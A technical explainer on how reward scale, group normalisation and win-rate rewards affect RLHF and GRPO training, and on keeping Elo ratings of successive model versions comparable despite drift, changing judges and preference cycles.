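Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by k, because both give exp(k × r(y)/β). Suppose the starting version writes two replies equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy writes the better reply 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards makes them differ by 2 and raises this to 88%, as would halving β.

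A change of units can do this by accident. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of model evaluation, converts Bradley–Terry scores to Elo points by multiplying them by the usual factor of 174 and adding 1500. If these points were used as the reward, adding 1500 would not change the best policy, but multiplying by 174 would have the same effect as dividing β by 174. In the example with two replies, the policy would almost never write the worse reply.

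An error in the preference model's confidence has the same effect on a smaller scale. Under-confident scores are too close together, which acts like a stronger penalty, and over-confident scores act like a weaker one. If a preference model is over-confident only about medical questions, for example, the policy will move further from its starting version on those questions than on others.

This derivation describes the end point of training, which real runs may never approach. At Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001, a score gap of 1 would multiply the odds between two replies by e^1000. The policy stopped far short of that, so the number and size of the training steps limited it much more than the penalty did. In that case, doubling the scores mainly doubles the gradient. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of a constant factor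 like this. A factor that changes during the run or differs between prompts is harder to cancel.

The formula also describes how the average score rises as the policy moves away from the starting version. If the starting version's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the policy π* scores s²/β higher on average and has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the starting version. Eliminating β gives a gain of s × √(2 × KL). Bai and colleagues observed that reward rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of KL for much of training, although they explained it by a more general argument about small changes to a policy. On this account, the scale of the reward determines how far the policy moves but does not change the path it takes.

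Some methods avoid a separate reward by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy by putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula for each judged pair. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used DPO for creative writing, with language models as judges. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The loss depends only on which story won, so there are no scores to rescale, but β still has to be chosen. They mostly set β to 0.02 and tried values from 0.002 to 0.1. They also computed Elo ratings for the policy at every tenth training step, with a separate table for each judge, but used them only to measure progress.

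### Normalising within a group of outputs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method introduced in 2024, has the policy write several outputs to each prompt and replaces every reward with

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A is the advantage, which multiplies ∇ ln π(y). Adding a constant to all the rewards raises their mean by the same amount, and multiplying them by k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by k, so neither changes A. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and they give the same values if they are first converted to Elo points and 1,500 is added to each.

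Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 also become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.03 means that people would prefer the best output to the worst only 50.7% of the time, but after normalisation it has as much influence as a gap of 3, which means they would prefer it 95% of the time. Normalisation removes unwanted changes of scale, but also real information about how much better one output is. If the KL penalty is a separate term, as it usually is in GRPO, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The penalty is then effectively weakest for prompts on which the outputs hardly differ, where the policy has the least reason to change.

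A laboratory can also lose a difference in scale that it introduced deliberately. Raychev and colleagues trained some of their judge models with GRPO, giving each correct verdict a reward of 1. To discourage judges from favouring whichever story came first, they added a bonus of 1 to every correct verdict if the majority was right in both orders. Within a group, the bonus applied to either all the correct verdicts or none, so it only changed their reward from 1 to 2. If six verdicts out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, with or without the bonus. Training raised one judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the researchers concluded that the bonus had no separate effect.

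If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common with pass-or-fail rewards, where every attempt at a hard task may fail. Comparing the attempts with each other can break such ties.

### Win rates as rewards

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced scores with win rates to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. For each prompt, the policy produced eight images, and a judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared every pair. An image's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat, and GRPO then normalised these rewards. People did not judge any of the training comparisons.

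Wang and colleagues wanted to stop over-optimisation, in which scores kept rising while the images got worse. With a scoring model called UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, they became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. The researchers attribute this to "illusory advantage". The scores within a group were nearly equal, so GRPO's division by their tiny standard deviation σ turned negligible differences into large advantages. They derive a factor of 1/σ in the gradient and argue that win rates avoid this problem by spreading out between 0 and 1.

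The derivation is incomplete, because the distances between the scores and their mean shrink in proportion to σ. After normalisation, every group whose rewards differ has a standard deviation of 1, whether the rewards were scores or win rates. Win rates also exaggerate small differences, since eight images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, even if nobody could tell them apart. They do limit outliers, because the best of eight images in a strict order always gets an advantage of 1.53, while an outlier can get up to 2.65 when the rewards are scores. A judge that sees both images may also be more accurate than one that scores them separately.

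Wang and colleagues ran an ablation that helps separate these effects. They used the UnifiedReward scores to determine which image in each pair scored higher, then trained on the resulting win rates. This changed only the form of the reward, since the judge was the same.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
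| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench, the researchers' own benchmark, and GenEval both test whether an image matches its prompt. Of the 5.84 points between the second row and the last on UniGenBench, 0.70 came from converting scores to win rates and 5.14 from switching to a better judge that compares images directly. Wang and colleagues nonetheless call relative comparison the key stabilising factor. Their evidence is sample images, which drifted much less towards darkness with the converted scores, so the conversion may well have made training more stable.

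The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro graded outputs for UniGenBench. Five people checked 400 of its decisions, and it agreed with their majority 83% of the time. This is some human evidence that the benchmark is sound, but the study does not report whether people prefer the new images.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's choices at random during training, and the UniGenBench result fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for dark images would not, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well the method resists a biased judge. The extra comparisons added a manageable amount of time. Groups of eight needed 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With groups of 16, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

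Similar rewards have since spread to text and to language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of long-form writing, includes a baseline that compares every pair of outputs to the same query and uses each output's win rate as its reward. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares agents' attempts in pairs instead of scoring them separately, and keeps a KL penalty. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on *ArenaRL* and reduces the number of comparisons by running a knockout tournament, seeded using one reference attempt. It ranks N attempts from 0 (the best) to N − 1 and sets the reward to 1 − rank/(N − 1). In a strict order, an attempt with a given rank beats N − 1 − rank others, so this reward equals the win rate from a full set of comparisons. A knockout among eight attempts takes only seven matches, but it leaves the order of the early losers uncertain.

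Without ties, the win rates in a group always average one half, so the average reward stays the same however much the policy improves. A laboratory that trains this way needs a separate measure of progress, such as Elo ratings of saved model versions.

### Ratings fitted to individual outputs

An early attempt to use Elo ratings themselves as rewards, now mainly of historical interest, came from game playing. In *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024) trained agents on four Atari games and rated each trajectory, a complete record of play of up to 5,000 steps. They paired stored trajectories at random, updated their ratings with the game-by-game Elo formula, and divided each change equally among the trajectory's steps. A neural network learned long-term values for individual steps from these changes, so ratings could carry over to similar situations in new games, and a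 trajectory did not need many comparisons of its own.

Ju and colleagues refer to expert preferences, but they used fixed rules, with no human or model judge, to choose between trajectories. In Pong, the rules preferred the trajectory with the better final score. If the scores were equal, two victories counted as a draw, and otherwise the longer game was preferred. Ju and colleagues report that their method learned faster than the alternatives and ended with better policies on all four games. They give these results only as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

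Ju and colleagues contradict themselves about the rating scale. They replaced the 400 in the Elo formula with a parameter η and set the K-factor to 0.04 × η, the same ratio as K = 16 to 400 in chess. In one passage they say that a smaller η makes training more volatile, but in their experiment, which tried values from 0.001 to 0.1, a larger η did so and sometimes made training collapse. The experimental result is consistent with the algebra. Because K is proportional to η, dividing every rating by η removes η from both the predicted win rates and the updates, so η only multiplies the rewards. The experiment in effect tested a hundredfold change in reward scale at a fixed learning rate. Agents trained with different values still played games of similar length, between 2,100 and 2,400 steps, as one would expect if the scale affects the speed and stability of learning more than its direction.

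Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, fit ratings to the attempts of software agents. The policy, a version of the open model Qwen3, makes eight attempts to fix a bug in a program, and automatic tests pass or fail each one. The method compares attempts only with others that had the same result. The current policy acts as the judge. It reads summaries of two attempts, picks the better one, and labels its preference slight, clear or strong. When judging, it also sees the correct solution, which it never sees while working on a task.

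The method then fits a Bradley–Terry score to each output, counting a clear preference twice and a strong one three times. When every output is compared with every other once and all results count equally, the scores rank outputs in the same order as their win rates. The fit is more useful with weighted results or missing comparisons, and Wu and colleagues have both. For sets of five or more, they pair outputs with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, so eight outputs need 20 comparisons instead of 28. With so few comparisons, some outputs win all of theirs. A small penalty on large scores keeps the scores of these outputs finite, but the spread of scores then depends partly on the penalty's strength.

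The method therefore standardises the scores within each set. It ignores attempts less than half a standard deviation from the average, compresses the remaining scores, centres them, and rescales them so that the largest is 1 or −1. In the main experiments, the researchers multiplied the result by 0.15 for failed attempts and by 0 for successful ones. A failed attempt receives between −0.15 and 0.15 and a successful one receives exactly 1, so the judge's preferences can never give a failure a higher reward than a success. The repeated rescaling discards much of the information about how strong those preferences are. If only two attempts fail, the better one always receives 0.15 and the worse one −0.15, even when the preference is slight.

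Wu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts from each reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the effect of the extra rewards small. If all eight attempts fail and their rewards are 0.15, −0.15 and six zeros, the best attempt gets an advantage of 0.17. In a group where half the attempts pass, each success gets 0.57. Full GRPO normalisation would change these figures to 2 and 1, so the policy would learn more from the best failure than from a success.

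They tested the trained agents on two collections of real software faults, letting each agent try every task three times.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with fitted rewards | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
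| 32 billion parameters, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small but appear in every row. The reported standard deviations, between 0.2 and 1.7 points, come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they exclude variation between training runs. A control experiment with random rewards in the same range reached 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 31.0% with tests only and 33.2% with fitted rewards. The gain therefore came from the ranking of the attempts, not from breaking ties at random. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but the smaller model did better after 270 steps with fitted rewards than after 400 steps without them.

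The contribution of the policy's own judgement is less clear, because the judge could compare each attempt with the correct solution. Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues compared 200 of the judge's choices with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by average F1 score (1 is perfect), was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, and was somewhat lower later in training. The judge changes whenever the policy does. Normalisation removes any change in the scale of its scores but cannot correct a change in which attempts it prefers.

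## Keeping ratings and rewards comparable from one version to the next

Drift is a change in ratings or rewards that does not come from a change in the quality of the outputs. The self-judging software agents are a clear example, since their judge changed whenever the policy did. Ratings of whole versions also drift, partly because of the Elo arithmetic and partly because judges and test conditions change. A laboratory has to account for both to measure how much better its tenth version is than its first.

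### Starting ratings and the moving zero

Since ratings have no natural zero, some programs set the average rating to zero. In the three-version example, the fitted ratings of 0, 92 and 148 would become −80, 12 and 68. If the laboratory adds a fourth version that is 52 points better than the third, the ratings become −110, −18, 38 and 90. Every old version has lost 30 points, although neither the models nor the judgments of them have changed. Fixing v0 at zero prevents this.

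Updating Elo ratings after each comparison produces the same shift less visibly. Each new version is given a starting rating, and each comparison then moves points from the loser to the winner without changing the total. If every version starts at 1000, the average rating of the pool stays at 1000 however good the versions become.

Suppose v0 and v1 have settled at 954 and 1046. When v2 enters at 1000, its rating is 46 points below v1's, although it is really 56 points better. It wins more often than the ratings predict and takes points from both older versions until the gaps are right. Ignoring noise, the ratings settle as follows:

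| Newest version | True lead over v0 | Its settled rating | Rating of v1 at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 92 | 1046 | 1046 |
| v2 | 148 | 1068 | 1012 |
| v3 | 200 | 1090 | 982 |

The rating gaps within the pool are correct at every stage, but a chart of the newest version's rating would show two gains of 22 points when the true gains were 56 and 52. This is rating deflation, in which the same rating comes to represent better outputs. If v2 started at v1's rating, v0 and v1 would each lose 19 points instead of 34. If v2 started 100 points above v1, the older versions would each gain about 15 points from it, causing inflation instead.

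Rating drift also occurs in chess. In 1995 the United States Chess Federation acknowledged that young players were improving faster than their ratings and taking points from established players, and its formula now includes bonus points for players who improve quickly. Drift is easier to identify in saved model versions than in chess players, whose ratings may fall because they are getting worse. A saved version cannot get worse, so any lasting change in its settled rating is drift. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, avoids a floating pool because two models that earn the same rating half a year apart may differ in quality.

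### Error along a chain of versions

If a laboratory compares each version only with the one before, v10's estimated lead over v0 is the sum of ten estimated gaps. With 400 comparisons per pair, each gap has a standard error of about 17 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of the sum is √10 × 17, or about 55 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends more than 100 points either way.

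A direct match between v10 and v0 estimates total progress much more precisely than the 4,000 comparisons spread along the chain. If v10 leads by 300 points, it wins about 85% of comparisons, and 400 comparisons give a standard error of 24 points. Matches with v0 are poor for measuring the latest step, though. Comparing v9 and v10 only through their separate matches with v0 gives a standard error of about 34 points, twice that of a direct match between them, so a laboratory needs to compare each new version with both v0 and the previous version.

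On the forum of Leela Chess Zero, an open project that trains chess networks through self-play, Ellis and MathAndreas (2018) discussed ratings based on matches between each network and its predecessor. Ellis pointed out that the margin of error was large compared with the typical change in rating. MathAndreas added that the error accumulated with every network, and proposed testing each one against a fixed network of known strength.

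A bias accumulates faster than random error, because it grows with the number of links rather than with its square root. The forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* gives an example from the sister project for Go, with partly illustrative numbers. Version 144 is rated 11300, and an outside program of fixed strength, Elf v0, beats it 85% of the time, which puts Elf at 11600. By version 150, the rating has risen to 11530 because successive networks each beat their predecessor about 55% of the time. At that rating, Elf should beat version 150 only 60% of the time, but it wins 80%. Measured against Elf, the gain from version 144 to version 150 is about 60 points, not 230. MathAndreas estimated that Leela Zero's ratings are generally inflated by roughly a factor of three.

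Selection can cause part of this inflation. Suppose a laboratory tests candidates that are exactly as good as the current version and keeps only those that win at least 55% of 400 comparisons. The few that pass will lead by about 41 points on average through luck alone, and the chain adds this lead to the rating each time a candidate is kept. The rest of the inflation can come from real improvement against the predecessor that does not carry over to other opponents, a form of non-transitivity.

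### Changes in judges and conditions

More comparisons reduce random error, but they do not correct for changes in the judges' preferences or the test conditions. When Bai and colleagues rated their baseline models, the gaps were smaller than those Askell and colleagues had found for similar models a few months earlier. Besides the change in sampling, Bai and colleagues named two possible causes: the workforce had changed, and the workers had mostly been chatting with better, RLHF-trained versions before the new test, which may have changed what they expected. All three changes happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

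There is now much better evidence that expectations rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, and voters did not know which models they were judging. The share of votes saying that both answers were bad averaged 17.1% across all the votes they studied, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

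Voters seem to have become harsher. The share rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter, though the study identifies voters by network address, which several people may use. People who arrived in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than people who arrived in 2023. Harder prompts could also explain the rise. It persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, but the data contained no prompt text, so these controls may have missed some change in what people asked.

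Voters rejected both answers more often in 2024, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that chose one answer, had no trend. Elo ratings fitted to decisive votes alone would therefore have been largely unaffected. The ratings drift, however, if the laboratory counts a rejection of both answers as half a win for each side. Ignoring ordinary ties, the lead of a model that wins 65% of decisive votes would shrink from 90 to 81 points as the share of rejections rises from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the rejections are dropped, the lead is 108 points both times.

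Replacing the judges can also change how models are rated relative to one another. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with experts as judges of six models and found that switching judges changed individual models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. It estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the judges change. Near a 50% win rate, 4.3 points is about 30 Elo points, which is more than the difference between any two successive versions of Meta's character models.

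Switching from human judges to a language model can have a far larger effect. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained the open model Alpaca-7B for three rounds, using separate preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the versions, and set the starting model's Elo rating to 1000 in each table.

| Third-round version's lead over the start | Human judges | GPT-4 |
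|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 364 points (89% win rate) | 245 points (80%) |
| Harmlessness | 238 points (80%) | 268 points (82%) |

The win rates in brackets are calculated from the rating gaps. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of judgements almost consistent, which is true of the direction of progress but not of its size. If they had switched from human judges to GPT-4 for the last round and kept the same zero point, the switch alone would have lowered the helpfulness rating by 119 points. No single conversion factor could correct this, because GPT-4's ratings show a smaller gain in helpfulness than the human ratings do, and a larger gain in harmlessness.

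### A frozen panel of anchors

Four remedies address drift in ratings, and each leaves some kind of drift in place.

| Remedy | Drift it removes | Drift it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen panel with fixed ratings | Moving zero, effects of starting ratings, error along the chain | Changes in judges, prompts and sampling |
| One joint fit of all results | Effects of starting ratings and of the order of results | Error along a chain; changes in judges and prompts |
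| Re-judging old pairs | Changes in judges that affect all pairs alike | Changes in prompts and sampling; error along a chain |
| Fixed prompts and sampling settings | Changes in test conditions | Changes in judges; all drift from the rating arithmetic |

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, describe a well-specified panel. Their benchmark tests agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II from recordings of human games. Each finished agent plays seven fixed opponents: a bot built into the game, whose rating they set to 1000, and six reference agents with ratings from 1380 to 1578. With R as the new agent's rating, the usual Elo formula gives its predicted win rate P(q) against each opponent q. If f(q) is the observed win rate, the fit chooses the R that minimises

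−Σ [f(q) × ln P(q) + (1 − f(q)) × ln(1 − P(q))]

Only the new agent's rating, R, varies, so adding an agent cannot change the panel's ratings. The paper's Elo formula has the ratings in the wrong order in the exponent. Its sum also omits the term for defeats, and without that term no finite rating would be the best fit.

The same fit works for versions of a language model. For example, the panel might be v0, v1 and v2, with ratings fixed at 0, 92 and 148. A new version plays 400 comparisons against each and wins 75%, 66% and 58%. The best rating is the one at which the predicted win rates add up to the same total as the observed ones. Here it is about 201, which predicts win rates of 76%, 65% and 58%. Its standard error is about 11 points, not counting errors in the panel's ratings. Those errors affect all later versions in a similar way, so they partly cancel when the laboratory compares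 two of them.

A panel stops working when a new version wins every comparison against it. Mathieu and colleagues warn that the rating is then infinite and that researchers have to add stronger opponents. In their results, AlphaStar Final, a much stronger agent from earlier work, comes close to this point. Its rating of 2968 implies odds of about 3,000 to 1 in its favor against the best reference agent, so the rating must depend on very few defeats. A laboratory should therefore add a new anchor while the old ones still win some comparisons. Each addition introduces a linking error, but there are far fewer of these errors than in a chain with one link per version.

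One anchor opponent is not enough to rank versions reliably, even while it still wins some games. To save money, Mathieu and colleagues tested their agents only against the built-in bot during training. Their three best agents beat it 95%, 97% and 98% of the time, but their ratings against the full panel were 1578, 1563 and 1548 respectively. Choosing by win rate against the bot would therefore have picked the lowest-rated of the three.

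The main drawback is that every new version must be compared with the whole panel. In *JP-TL-Bench*, each new model translates 70 prompts, and a language-model judge compares the results with those of 20 anchors. The resulting 1,400 judgements cost about $6.59 per model, and this stays the same as the number of models grows, whereas a full round robin becomes more expensive with every entrant. The same number of human judgements would be expensive. The benchmark's scores are also meant to be comparable only while the panel, the judge model, its prompt and settings, and the code that combines the results all stay the same. This restriction is sensible because if judges become less consistent, every win rate moves towards 50%, and a new version that is better than the panel gets a lower rating although its outputs have not changed.

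### Refitting and re-judging

A joint fit of all results since the beginning needs a complete record of past comparisons but no new ones. The drawback is that later comparisons also change the ratings of old versions. A rating published in January may differ in June, so a chart of progress should take all its points from the same fit. If each version was compared only with the one before it, the joint fit gives exactly the same rating gaps as adding up the successive differences, with the same accumulated error.

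The Bradley–Terry fit treats old and new comparisons as equally good evidence of the same underlying model strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a case where this assumption fails because the mix of prompts changes over time, and some models leave the pool. The resulting ranking differed considerably from the one produced when those models stayed. A retired model's rating reflects only the old prompts, while the remaining models are also rated on new ones. According to the study, the fit should remain robust if every model keeps being compared, so a laboratory would need to include old versions in new comparisons occasionally.

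Changes in the judges need a different correction. The extended fit by Liu and colleagues estimates how sharply each judge distinguishes the models, so it can help when new judges are noisier than the old ones. The new judges' more evenly split choices would then lower their estimated sharpness instead of pulling the ratings together. This requires old and new judges to have compared some of the same versions, and it does not help if the new judges are just as consistent but have different tastes.

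Re-judging old pairs tests for such changes directly. The laboratory stores the prompts and outputs from some early comparisons and later gives the same texts to the current judges. Because the texts are unchanged, a different win rate can only come from the judges, the way they see the outputs, or chance. If the two rounds are independent and each has 400 judgements, the difference between the win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so only a change of at least about 7 points, or 49 Elo points near an even win rate, would stand out. Generating new outputs from the old versions would also reveal changes in sampling or software, but the laboratory could not separate these from changes in the judges.

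Chen and colleagues showed that old pairs can be used to correct drift as well as detect it. For each frozen model, they used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly change in judges' harshness, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in rejections of both answers from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction worked because the drift was nearly the same for all models. It would fail if, for example, judges had become stricter only about long answers and one version wrote longer answers than the rest.

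Language-model judges can change suddenly when a provider updates them. The method in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) keeps a set of texts with fixed human scores and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product under test cannot affect these texts, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores means the judge has changed. The method tracks the evidence for a change with a running total that works like a gambler's winnings, starting at 1 and not expected to grow while the judge stays the same. An alarm goes off when the total passes a high threshold, which is set to keep the risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the team checks.

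In tests, the method identified an unannounced change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. The complete monitor, which also uses a cheap judge for every item, cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. Li tested scores for single outputs, so a laboratory with pairwise judgements would have to adapt the method, for example by tracking how often the current judge agrees with stored human choices. When the alarms for the judge and the product go off close together, the rule attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real decline in the product at the same time.

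Fixing the prompts and sampling settings is the easiest precaution, but it becomes less useful over time. The policy may come to handle every prompt in the set well, after which comparisons barely distinguish one version from the next, and prompts that leak into the training data make progress look larger than it is. Sometimes new settings are also better than the old ones. When Bai and colleagues turned off top-p sampling, they did so for the baseline models as well, which kept the new comparisons fair but meant the results could no longer be compared directly with the older table.

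### When the preference model changes

Rewards drift even if the human judges stay the same, because a retrained preference model has its own zero and scale. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each prompt's zero is arbitrary. The scale depends on how consistent the judges are. If judges prefer the better of two replies 90% of the time, a well-fitted model puts the scores 2.20 apart. If new judges choose at random in a fifth of their comparisons, the better reply wins 82% of the time and the gap falls to 1.52.

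Adding a constant to all the rewards for a given prompt does not affect which policy is best, but rescaling the rewards acts like changing the KL penalty. Both make it difficult to monitor progress, because an average reward of 2.5 last week and 2.0 this week may describe equally good policies.

Bai and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how the accuracy of different preference models fell as the replies improved. They looked at comparisons in which both replies scored above a threshold. To make the threshold comparable across models, they added an offset to each model's scores so that all the models had the same mean on the test data. Calculating the offset takes one pass through the held-out replies, but those replies have to stay the same. If a laboratory replaces them every week with outputs from its newest policy, the offset will remove the policy's improvement from the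 scores.

Applying a single offset to all scores does not remove differences in zero point between prompts. Subtracting the score of one stored reply to each prompt would remove them. Neither correction changes the scale of the scores or how the model ranks replies to the same prompt. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation on the held-out data would equalise the spread, but it would also hide a real change in how clearly people distinguish good replies from bad ones.

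Dai and colleagues instead trained one unified preference model for each criterion on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds, and used it to score every version. The versions' scores on each criterion therefore shared a zero and scale. The unified helpfulness model ranked 74.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 75.7% to 78.1% for the models from single rounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unified model, because its test data came from all three rounds. A larger drawback is that the unified models needed data from every round, so they could score the versions afterwards but could not supply the rewards used to train them.

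Training methods that reuse old outputs have a more immediate problem, because they can mix scores from the old preference model with scores from the new one. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a policy to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction. A language model compared short stretches of traffic, and a reward model learned from its choices. The policy learned from stored experience, and the researchers recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever they updated the reward model. Differences between stored rewards therefore always reflected the steps themselves, not which version of the reward model had scored them.

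Their reward model was an ensemble of three small networks, so rescoring took little compute. Rescoring Anthropic's helpfulness data would require running a far larger model on about 236,000 replies after each weekly update. Methods that discard outputs after using them have much less to rescore. Rescoring also doesn't prevent the average reward from jumping between updates, and any mistakes in the new reward model affect all the stored data. In methods like the traffic study's, which also train a network to predict future rewards, its predictions still reflect the old scale until it has learned from the new scores.

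## Detecting versions that beat one another in a cycle

Anchors and steady judging conditions make ratings comparable over time, but one number per version cannot describe some sets of results. Suppose judges prefer v1 to v0 in 70% of comparisons, v2 to v1 in 70%, and v0 to v2 in 70%. The versions form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings could predict these results only if v1 were rated above v0, v2 above v1, and v0 above v2, which is impossible.

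### How the schedule changes the ratings

A rating program will still return a rating for each of the three versions in the cycle. Each version wins 70% of its comparisons against one opponent and 30% against the other, so it wins half overall if the laboratory judges all three pairs equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit matches each version's total wins, so it gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

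If the laboratory judges only neighbouring versions, it finds a gap of 147 points between v0 and v1 and another 147 between v1 and v2. That puts v2 294 points above v0, with a predicted win rate of 84%, when in fact it wins 30%. As with any chain of neighbours, nothing in the fit reveals the problem. Other schedules give other answers:

| Comparisons for each neighbouring pair | Comparisons of v2 with v0 | Fitted lead of v2 over v0 |
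|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 294 points |
| 400 | 100 | 143 points |
| 400 | 400 | 0 points |
| 100 | 400 | −95 points |

The outputs and the judges' preferences are the same in every row. The schedule affects only how precise the ratings are when results follow the Bradley–Terry model, but otherwise it helps determine the ratings themselves.

A laboratory can also change the schedule by accident. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that an agent's Elo rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. Suppose the laboratory saves v1 three times within a few training steps and judges every pair in the pool equally often. Then v2 beats three opponents and loses to one, and its fitted rating is 113 points above v0's. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the same warning about agents that aren't identical but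 perform alike, as versions saved close together normally do.

### Results that have an order but do not add up

A milder failure occurs when there is no cycle but the gaps between scores don't add up. Bai and colleagues consider three preference-model scores, a, b and c, with a 2 units above b and b 2 units above c. Even if people agree with both gaps, preferring the higher-scoring side 88% of the time, they need not prefer a to c 98% of the time, as a 4-unit gap would imply. Bai and colleagues would expect their preference to correspond to a gap of less than 4 units.

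Careless judging alone can cause such a shortfall. If judges choose at random in a tenth of comparisons, an underlying gap of 2 units appears as 1.68. Two such gaps add up to 3.36, but an underlying gap of 4 units appears as only 2.65. The versions still rank in the same order.

When rating gaps don't add up, the Elo fit can also put versions in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of three-player examples. In one, version A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit still puts B 77 points above A, because B beats C so often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the same weakness in standard RLHF, which favours the output with the highest average win rate and may pass over one that beats every alternative.

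Human votes on language models depart from the formula too. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Arena and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predict. If this factor multiplies the log-odds, a predicted lead of 50 points becomes about 69, and the stronger version wins 60% of the votes instead of 57%. The paper's explanation is that people comparing near-copies judge them on the few details that differ. This could also cause the shortfall that Bai and colleagues expected.

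### Where cycles come from

A cycle can arise without any judge being inconsistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, noticed that majority votes can run in a circle although every voter has a clear ranking. Three equal groups of judges who care about different qualities are enough:

| Share of judges | What they value most | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
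| One third | Accuracy | v2, v1, v0 |
| One third | Brevity | v1, v0, v2 |
| One third | Warmth | v0, v2, v1 |

Versions can beat one another in a cycle when judges have different preferences. For example, two thirds of the judges may prefer v1 to v0, two thirds may prefer v2 to v1, and two thirds may prefer v0 to v2. Different kinds of prompt can also produce a cycle, for instance if v2 is best at code and v0 is best at letters.

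Differences in taste cannot explain every cycle, however. Anyone who ranks three outputs in order can agree with at most two of the three preferences that make up the cycle. If the same mix of judges and prompts goes into every pair, the three win rates therefore add up to at most 200%. The 70% cycle adds up to 210%, so it needs another explanation. Some judges may contradict themselves, or the pairs may have had different judges. Discarding unsure comparisons can also push the total above 200%. If each third of the judges has a clear preference about only one pair, a different pair for each third, and the laboratory drops the unsure comparisons, the remaining win rates could all be 100%.

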